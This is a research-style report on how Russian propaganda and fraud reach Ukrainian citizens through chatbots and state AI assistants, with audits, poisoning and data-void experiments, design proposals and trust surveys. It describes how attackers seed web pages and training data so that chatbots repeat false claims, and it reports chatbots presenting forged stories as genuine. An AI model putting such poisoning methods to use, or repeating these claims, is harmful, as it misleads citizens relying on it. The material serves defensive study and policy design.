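On 16 March 2022, hackers put a deepfake, a video made or altered with AI, on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. It showed President Zelensky apparently telling soldiers to lay down their arms, and it spread on social networks. The head didn't fit the body and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky quickly published a real one. There is no public evidence that any unit surrendered because of the deepfake. One made today would look much better, so the early warning and quick reply offer more useful lessons than the video's flaws.

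Ordinary fraud has done harm that is easier to measure. In June 2022 Ukrainian police said a gang had stolen about 100 million hryvnias from over 5,000 people, using more than 400 websites that offered payments from EU countries to collect bank card details. Comparable figures for false Diia sites and bots don't seem to exist. Diia.AI gives users a link to pay traffic fines, which may make a fraudster's payment link look normal. The digital ministry could let people pay only inside the app and tell them never to pay through a link from outside it.

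Hackers also target officials. The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine reports that in late 2025 hackers emailed state institutions a link to a copy of their regional administration's website. The page offered a list of bomb shelters, but anyone who downloaded it got a program that collected data and let the hackers run commands on the computer. The hackers aimed each campaign at a single region, which made the bait more believable. The agency doesn't say how many people opened the file. The Security Service of Ukraine reports that other hackers tried to take over a leading television group's systems in 2025 to publish propaganda in its name, and that it stopped them.

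In 2026 pro-Russian outlets continued to forge news about Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how they blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June. They also spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and falsely reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. When asked about this story, Meta's chatbot presented it as a real *Le Point* report, and its answer included no doubts until the sixth paragraph. NPR doesn't measure how many people believed either story.

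### How propaganda reaches a chatbot

False stories can reach a chatbot's answers through the text that the model learned from months or years earlier. They can also come in through retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web after the user asks a question and gives the model the pages it finds.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state media in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages used to train models. Russian state outlets supplied 8.26 million English pages, more than those of any other country except the United States. Government-controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest increase came mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. But state media made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025. The poisoning experiments didn't test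 whether a few hundred documents could change a model's account of a well-reported war.

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the builders of a European model excluded sites under EU sanctions and sites in the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Blocking sites does not catch copies of their material elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in notes that users of X had added to posts.

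Training a model on more Ukrainian text may not protect it either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared how Google's Gemma 3 and three models built from it for Ukrainian or Russian users responded to ten disputed claims, including denials of the Bucha massacre. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The models ran without the instructions and filters that a ministry would add, and ten claims is a small sample. Still, Siaivo is also built on Gemma, so its developers should test it in Russian as well as Ukrainian.

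Other models also answer differently depending on the language. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi describes asking six models seven questions about the war. StopFake reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but that several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points.

Retrieval gives a propagandist faster results, particularly in a data void, a subject that reliable sources have barely covered. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 such subjects and asked three chatbots about them. Their page appeared in 31% of the answers, or 42% when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. The chatbots added a warning to only about a quarter of the answers that used the page's content. The questions contained the researchers' chosen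 terms, so the rate for ordinary questions would be lower. But the first minutes after a missile strike are also a data void, because people start asking questions before officials have published anything.

### Why the audits disagree

In the best-known audit, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to their report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. UNITED24 Media reports that the researchers asked about each claim in an innocent, a leading and a malicious way, which produced 450 answers.

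Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a far lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure claims, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

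Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked directly whether something had happened, for example whether Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network. Someone who asks why he banned it assumes that he did, and chatbots often go along with the assumption. In addition, three of the 13 questions were about famous claims that journalists had thoroughly debunked.

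The two studies agree much better on how often chatbots link to the network. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers (12%) did so. Alyukov and colleagues found links in 34 of 416 answers (8%), none of which were to questions about famous claims. Without those questions, the share rises to 34 of 320 (11%). In both studies, chatbots linked to the network in roughly one in nine answers to questions about its more obscure stories.

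Sadeghi and Blachez believe the network is deliberately trying to influence AI models, while Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids. Both could be right, since Guerra and colleagues showed that someone can fill a void on purpose. Blocking the network's sites wouldn't be enough. In the Harvard study, Gemini 2.5 Flash never linked to the network, but it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Diia.AI runs on a Gemini model, though probably not that version.

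The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, measured how often chatbots cite sources attributed to the Russian state. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in each of five languages, none of them Ukrainian. The chatbots cited such sources in 18% of the 300 answers. The share rose with the slant of the question, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. These figures aren't rates of false answers, because a chatbot can cite a Russian source to correct it. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network.

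In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six popular chatbots, which debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. In another test from that month, the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group that the EU has sanctioned. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers could have served the propagandists. Demos used some older models through developers' tools, and OpenAI objected that it had since retired the model Demos tested and had never offered it in ChatGPT.

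| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims, each asked three ways | Answers repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 direct questions | Answers supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions in five languages | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
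| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims in three languages | Answers that could serve propaganda | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims, each asked two ways | Answers that didn't fully debunk the claim | About 25% |

Chatbots seem to be improving. They debunked 48.2% of the claims in NewsGuard's 2025 test of the Pravda network, according to The Decoder, and about 75% in the later NPR test. But the NPR test used different claims, fewer chatbots and no openly malicious questions, so the real improvement may be smaller. That test was also entirely in English.

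### An assistant that reads only official texts

These audits tested general-purpose chatbots, most of which could search the web. Leksa answers only from the Justice Ministry's checked texts, so a propagandist can't influence it by publishing web pages. Its model may still have learned false claims in training, but those are more likely to affect answers about the war than instructions for registering a birth.

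*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports an Icelandic experiment with this design. A university service that uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the EU answered 287 questions twice, once from its own archive of expert articles and once from the open web. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked, but in only 6% of the archive answers. The gap partly reflects the rules of the test, because reviewers could fault the archive only for being out of date.

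Only about half of the archive answers addressed the question, compared with 92% of the web answers. When the archive lacked the information, the model usually said so instead of inventing an answer. Using the archive's approved sources didn't make the answers much more accurate. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% of those from the archive and 85% of those from the web factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

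The Icelandic service also gave the model a list of trusted websites and asked it to prefer them. This raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to only 21%. If a ministry wants its assistant to use only approved texts, ordinary software should block everything else.

The Icelandic archive dated from 2013, and rules in wartime Ukraine go out of date much faster. In August 2025, for example, the government began allowing men aged 18 to 22 to leave the country. An assistant using the previous month's text would have told a 20-year-old that he had to stay. Each approved text should carry the date it took effect, the date someone last checked it and a date for the next check. The assistant should show users the first two dates, and software should withdraw a text when its next check is overdue.

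Attackers can also put false information on an official page by breaking into the website. An assistant reading government sites live in January 2022 could have repeated the attackers' message as official news. Leksa and Diia.AI should use separate, staff-approved copies of these pages, even if a new rule then takes an hour longer to reach them.

### Mobilisation and evacuation

Questions about military service need special care because Russia produces so much propaganda about it. In the study by Maristany de las Casas, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in nearly a quarter of their answers about Ukrainian military recruitment. A state assistant would avoid those sources, but it could still give a man wrong advice about whether he can defer his service. It should quote the current rule with its date, then direct him to an official or a lawyer who can check his documents.

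Evacuation is harder because the right answer may change within an hour. A model that rewords an order could turn "leave by 18:00" into "leave from 18:00". The assistant should show the latest official notice word for word, with the time and area it covers. If it has no notice, it should say so and give an emergency number, because people might take silence to mean their town is safe.

Official sources may also contradict each other. Suppose the regional administration tells people to leave by the northern road, but the emergency service has just reported that the road is closed. The assistant should decline to choose, show both notices with their times and alert a duty officer. A contradiction about a housing grant could wait until the next day, but someone has to settle one about an evacuation within minutes. The assistant should decline to choose only when approved sources contradict each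 other. Otherwise, an attacker could stop it from answering by publishing a false notice anywhere on the web.

### Proving that a message is genuine

People also need to be able to tell whether an urgent message really comes from the state. The government could sign each notice digitally with a secret key that only authorised officials can use, and Diia could check the signature with a matching public key stored in the app. This works offline, so someone in a shelter could scan a code on a poster and learn whether the notice is genuine. Most people will never check a signature themselves, so the app should do it automatically and show a plain result.

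A signature doesn't stop an attacker from resending last month's real evacuation order, so the signed text should include the area and the order's issue and expiry times. An attacker who stole the key could sign false notices. Urgent notices should therefore require signatures from two officials with separate keys, and the state needs a rehearsed procedure for cancelling keys.

Each region should also have one well-known place for urgent notices, so that people don't have to compare Telegram channels during an air raid. If that place existed only online, an attack like the one on Kyivstar would cut people off from it. Radio, text messages, posters and local officials should repeat the same notice with the same reference number, which people could later look up in Diia.

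Some people will ask a chatbot whether a notice is real. In tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, one model said a fake council poster was official. Diia.AI should search the list of signed notices and report whether the notice is there, rather than judge it by how convincing it looks. An ordinary program can do this check without a language model.

Officials can write some corrections in advance, as the warning about the Zelensky deepfake shows. A ministry could prepare short statements saying that it never asks for card details in a chat, or that a register failure hasn't changed who owns a flat. It should publish them where general chatbots can also find them, since many people will ask ChatGPT before Diia. NPR reports research suggesting that models give much better answers once fact-checks are in their training data. Getting them into the training data takes months, so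 in an emergency the ministry has to publish within minutes and rely on chatbots to look up the correction.

### The government's own propaganda

The same controls would help a government that wanted to use its assistant for propaganda. A ministry that chooses every text the assistant may read can leave out those that embarrass the ministry. Einarsson and colleagues warn that a public body can restrict access to information by selecting the texts. The service they tested receives state money but is editorially independent, whereas the Justice Ministry runs Leksa itself.

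Since February 2022, several of Ukraine's largest television channels have produced a joint news programme with government support, and many journalists have accused it of favouring the government. A state AI assistant could develop a similar bias, perhaps without anyone ordering it, if staff avoided sources that their minister disliked.

Omissions would be harder to detect than lies. In a country short of soldiers, an assistant could mislead a man by correctly explaining his duty to register for military service but never mentioning his right to a deferment. An independent group could test for this by asking pairs of questions about duties and rights, then checking whether the assistant explains both equally fully.

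A chatbot can also serve a government by refusing to answer. Euronews (2026) reports that in Samokhodskyi's test, Alice, a chatbot made by the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer questions in English. Ukraine has good reasons to keep some wartime information secret, such as the route of an evacuation convoy. In those cases the assistant should say openly that it can't answer, and never give a false answer.

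Some political questions are outside a service assistant's role. In July 2025 parliament passed a law that weakened the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, then reversed it after protests. If a citizen had asked Diia.AI whether the first law was a good idea, it should have shown her the text and left the argument to journalists and politicians. When the assistant does give the government's opinion, it should label it as the government's.

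The ministry could also misuse users' questions. Diia users log in, so the system can link questions about leaving the country or avoiding military service to the people who asked them, even if the gateway hides their names from the model. A man who fears that a recruitment office will read his question may instead ask an anonymous Telegram channel, where he is more likely to meet Russian propaganda. Leksa already gives advice without asking for personal data, and Diia.AI could do the same for general questions. The law should forbid passing question logs to recruitment offices, and an outside auditor should be able to check who has read them. The ministry should also publish the assistant's standing instructions, its list of sources and a record of every change to either.

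## Surveys and experiments on public trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a service, while trustworthiness is whether that reliance is justified. A man who avoids Diia.AI because he thinks a recruitment office will read his questions doesn't trust it, but he may be right or wrong about the risk. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that governments should want people to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't, rather than simply aim for more trust.

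Surveys can measure only how much people trust a service, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. In early December 2024, most Ukrainians presumably relied on the Justice Ministry's registers without hesitation, while attackers were preparing to bring them down. Other people may refuse to use a well-protected service because of a forged message about a leak.

### The main survey

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has surveyed Ukrainians about digital state services every year since 2020. UNDP's *Analytical Report “Public opinion on state electronic services in Ukraine in 2025”* (2026) presents the latest survey, for which interviewers called random mobile numbers between 19 September and 5 October 2025 and completed 2,015 interviews with adults. The margin of error is up to 2.9 percentage points for the full sample and larger for subgroups.

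KIIS left out people in occupied areas and people who had gone abroad since February 2022, though both groups have strong reasons to deal with the state remotely. It also weighted the answers to match voter rolls from 2019 and population figures from 2021, so the results may be skewed if the people who have left since then differ from those who stayed.

The share of adults who had used a state e-service in the past year was 64% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025, according to the full report on the site of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. UNDP presents the results as growth because the share rose between 2024 and 2025. The share who had used Diia was 51% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

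Diia use fell partly because fewer people needed its services for displaced people. In 2023, 14% of Diia users registered as displaced through it or applied for the payment for displaced people, compared with 6% in 2024. If these users had no other reason to open Diia, this decline would account for about half of the drop in its use.

The table shows use in the year before the survey.

| Group | Used any state e-service | Used Diia | Never go online |
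|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 59% | 48% | 7% |
| Aged 18–29 | 75% | 71% | 1% |
| Aged 60–69 | 52% | 36% | 7% |
| Aged 70 or over | 37% | 22% | 34% |
| Villages | 56% | 43% | 11% |
| Cities of 100,000 or more | 62% | 53% | 4% |
| People with disabilities | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Low income | 49% | 35% | 13% |

Use of online state services varies far more by age than by where people live. Among people over 70, it rose from 22% to 37% in a year, but a third of this age group never go online, so a better chatbot wouldn't reach that third directly.

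People with disabilities use Diia much less than other adults but use e-services overall almost as much, partly because more of them use the Pension Fund's own portal. Many are also old, which accounts for some of the gap in Diia use. The results don't separate blind people from, say, wheelchair users, so the ministry can't use them to determine who would benefit from Diia.AI's voice mode.

Among people who had used an e-service, 85% called the experience positive. Most of these chose "rather positive", an answer which included that something needed improving. KIIS asked only people who had obtained a service, so it will have missed some who tried and gave up. Sapiens' *GovTech Pulse Research*, an April 2025 survey, found that 75% were satisfied with the government's digital services and 86% with those of businesses.

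### Distrust and fear of leaks

Of the people who hadn't used any e-service, 15.5% gave distrust as a reason, down from 26% in 2024. That is about 6% of all adults, compared with 11% in 2024. Far more non-users (77%) said they hadn't needed an e-service.

Distrust hardly varied with age. Among non-users, 14% of those under 30 and 15% of those over 70 gave it as a reason for not using Diia. Lack of skills was a reason for 1% of the younger group and 40% of the older one. Older non-users therefore seem to need help using Diia more than reassurance that it is safe.

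KIIS came closest to measuring fear of leaks when it asked respondents to choose up to three features of an e-service that mattered most. The share who chose protection of personal data fell from 23% in 2022 to 15%. This doesn't show that fewer people fear a leak, because some may take protection for granted and others may assume their data leaked years ago.

The second most popular choice was a telephone number to call if something went wrong (21%). Only 9% chose an online chat with a consultant.

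Telephone surveys probably underestimate distrust. *Public opinion polls* (Mishchenko, 2026) reports that in December 2025, 53% of Ukrainians surveyed by KIIS said they trusted polls from long-established institutions and only 10% said they didn't. But people who distrust pollsters are more likely to hang up, and Ukrainians have good reason to be wary of strangers who call with questions about their dealings with the state.

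### Official figures and what use can show

The digital ministry counts many more Diia users than KIIS does. Glavnoe's *Diia already has 23 million users* reports the ministry's claim that the 23 million were about 81% of adults, which implies an adult population of about 28 million. At KIIS's figure of 48%, that population would include fewer than 14 million users.

Both figures can be right. The ministry seems to count everyone who has joined, while KIIS asked about the past year. The ministry's total can also include refugees and people who only show their passport on their phone and wouldn't describe that as receiving a service. The number of people who use Diia in a year is more useful for planning counters or server capacity than the number who have ever joined.

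The two sources agree better on recent growth. The ministry says that 2 million people joined in 2025, and the increase KIIS found, from 42% to 48%, would be about 1.8 million people. UNDP's press release gives 48% as the share of e-service users who had used Diia, but in the full report that figure is the share of all adults, and the share of e-service users is about 81%.

Neither figure measures trust, particularly in wartime, when people may use a service out of need. Among displaced people, 72% had used a state e-service, well above the average. They had lost homes and papers and often needed a payment that only the state could give them. A woman who applies through Diia because her old service centre is in an occupied town may worry about her data but have no better choice. Similarly, queuing for hours for paper tickets during the railway outage didn't show confidence in them.

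People's preferences when they have a choice are better evidence of trust. KIIS asked e-service users which way of getting services was most convenient and effective. Half said online, 12% a service centre, and 32% said both were equally good. Users over 70 preferred the centre, by 36% to 28%.

In late 2024 the Eastern Europe Foundation surveyed more than 4,400 people at service centres, mostly visitors. It reports that 80% knew about electronic services but came in person, and that two-thirds of visitors hadn't tried to get the service online although they knew they could. Some may distrust Diia, but others may simply want a clerk to check their papers, so this result is no better a measure of trust than Diia's user count.

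People can also like a service without trusting the government that runs it. In a Razumkov Centre survey reported in OstroV's *Ukrainians trust the AFU, MID, National Guard, Security Service the most* (2026), the government and parliament were the least trusted institutions. A study of 882 citizens and 239 officials in the Dnipropetrovsk region, described by Science 2.0, concluded that trust in public figures was a key factor in keeping wartime services going. The influence could also run the other way, since good service may lead people to trust officials more.

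### Opinions about AI

There seems to be no published representative survey of Diia.AI's users, or of whether Ukrainians would let AI handle their official business. The OECD has surveyed people in its member countries about government use of AI, for *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), but Ukraine isn't a member.

Broader polls differ even on how many Ukrainians use AI. Komersant's *27% of Ukrainians regularly use AI, according to a KMIS poll* reports that KIIS interviewed 1,003 people by telephone in January 2026 and found that 27% used AI regularly. Digital State UA reports that the government's 2025 survey of digital skills found that 42% of adults use AI tools. Gradus' *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it* gives the highest figure, 85% in March 2026, but this includes occasional users. Gradus normally surveys people through its own phone app,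 which would leave out those least likely to use AI.

Gradus also reports that most users still prefer to deal with a person in sensitive matters. Sapiens found that 47% of Ukrainians supported the development of AI, but only 35% of those aged 60 or over did. Differences by education are even larger. Babel's *Survey*, citing the KIIS poll, reports that 42% of people with higher education used AI regularly, compared with 7% of those with secondary or vocational training. Someone who has never used a chatbot may not know that it can invent an answer, so the ministry can't assume that Diia.AI's users have learned caution from other chatbots.

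### How cyberattacks change confidence

The political scientists Ryan Shandler and Miguel Gomez studied a real ransomware attack that disabled computers at a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, in September 2020. About three weeks after the attack, they surveyed 707 people in the surrounding state and compared those who knew about it with similar people who didn't. Those who knew were less confident that the government could prevent future attacks, by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The true difference could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.37 points.

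That effect is small, but Gomez and Shandler call it "sharp and enduring" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*. They write that 83% of respondents reported some loss of trust. But they surveyed people only once, after the attack, so they couldn't measure how anyone's trust had changed or how long the change lasted. People who already worried about hacking may also have been more likely to notice the news.

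Their explanation is that the attack made people angry, which raised confidence in the government, and filled them with dread, which lowered it more. Their own estimates don't support this. Multiplying each emotion's increase by its effect on confidence gives:

Anger: 0.493 × 0.135 ≈ +0.07

Dread: 0.163 × (−0.370) ≈ −0.06

The two effects roughly cancel, so something else must explain the drop of 0.2 points.

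Randomised experiments assign who sees the news, so their results don't depend on who happens to notice it. In the most relevant one, *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti, 2024), about 600 people in each of the United States, Britain and Israel watched simulated attacks on critical infrastructure. Trust in the government's ability to protect people didn't fall in any of the three countries, and it rose in the United States because people became angry. However, a simulation is less frightening than a real attack, and it didn't cut participants off from services such as hospitals.

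Trust in a particular system may be more fragile than trust in a government. Georgia Tech's *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 American voters around the 2024 election. Fictional news reports of cyberattacks reduced their trust in the election, even when the reported target was the power grid. Belief that the count was accurate fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among postal voters. If Ukrainians react the same way, a cyberattack on the railway could reduce users' trust in Diia.

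People's location and earlier beliefs also affect their reactions. *Trust at Risk* (2024) reports that, among the same 707 Germans, trust was highest near the hospital and lowest far away, perhaps because people at a distance imagined something worse. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed people just before and after an attack on an Israeli hospital and found that they interpreted it largely in line with what they already thought about cyberattacks.

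None of these experiments took place in Ukraine, where people have lived with attacks for years. The attack on the Justice Ministry's registers came between the 2024 and 2025 KIIS surveys, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Between the two surveys, use of e-services rose and fewer non-users gave distrust as a reason for not using them, so the attack doesn't seem to have driven many people away for long. It may still have reduced trust for some weeks, or kept use from rising further.

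Some people would probably blame their own government for a long outage. In a KIIS survey about electricity shortages, 54% of respondents named Russian shelling as the main cause, but 31% blamed the Ukrainian authorities, largely for poor preparation (RazomUA, *One in three Ukrainians blame the government for the blackouts*).

Explaining an attack may help calm people. In the Düsseldorf study, people who knew more details felt less dread, though calmer people may simply have read more. Reassurance may wear off quickly. Researchers at UC San Diego showed Americans an official video about election security, which raised trust even when a video of Donald Trump alleging fraud followed it, but the effect was gone a week later. During a month-long register outage, the ministry should therefore keep publishing what works, what doesn't and what it has checked, rather than rely on one reassuring statement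 on the first day.

### Wrong answers and human contact

People's trust in a government chatbot depends on what they ask it. *An experimental study of public trust in AI chatbots in the public sector* (Naomi Aoki, 2020) reports an online experiment in Japan that compared trust in chatbots with trust in human officials. People trusted a chatbot's answers about support for parents less than its answers about sorting rubbish. Telling them how the chatbot would benefit citizens raised trust only slightly.

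When AI makes a mistake, the public may blame the officials who use it. In an American experiment on using AI to check election signatures, respondents blamed election officials more than algorithms for errors, although this varied with the type of error and the respondent's party. The digital ministry therefore shouldn't expect people to excuse a wrong refusal just because an AI model wrote it.

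Experiments outside public services suggest that people often won't notice an AI's mistakes. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Diia.AI's users may be easier to mislead than these participants because its answers come from the state.

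However, people may be no more easily misled by a machine than by another person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. People who accept a chatbot's mistake might also have accepted it from a clerk, although a chatbot's mistake reaches more people.

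Promising human involvement can raise trust in AI. In another Japanese experiment, published in 2021, Aoki asked people about using AI to draw up care plans for people who need nursing. They trusted the process more when told that a human would still be involved than when AI worked alone. She did not test whether human involvement improved the plans, and people might have been just as reassured by an official who approved every plan without reading it.

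The ministry could use real replies from Diia.AI to test whether people trust correct replies more than wrong ones. Researchers would show participants some correct replies and some containing a known mistake, and ask what they would do next. Half the participants would also see a telephone number for a member of staff. The number would be useful if people rang more often about the wrong replies than the right ones, but not if it only made them more confident in every reply, including the wrong ones.

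Such a test would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people who question a wrong reply. Researchers should recruit some participants in person at service centres, because an online experiment would miss the third of people over 70 who never use the internet.
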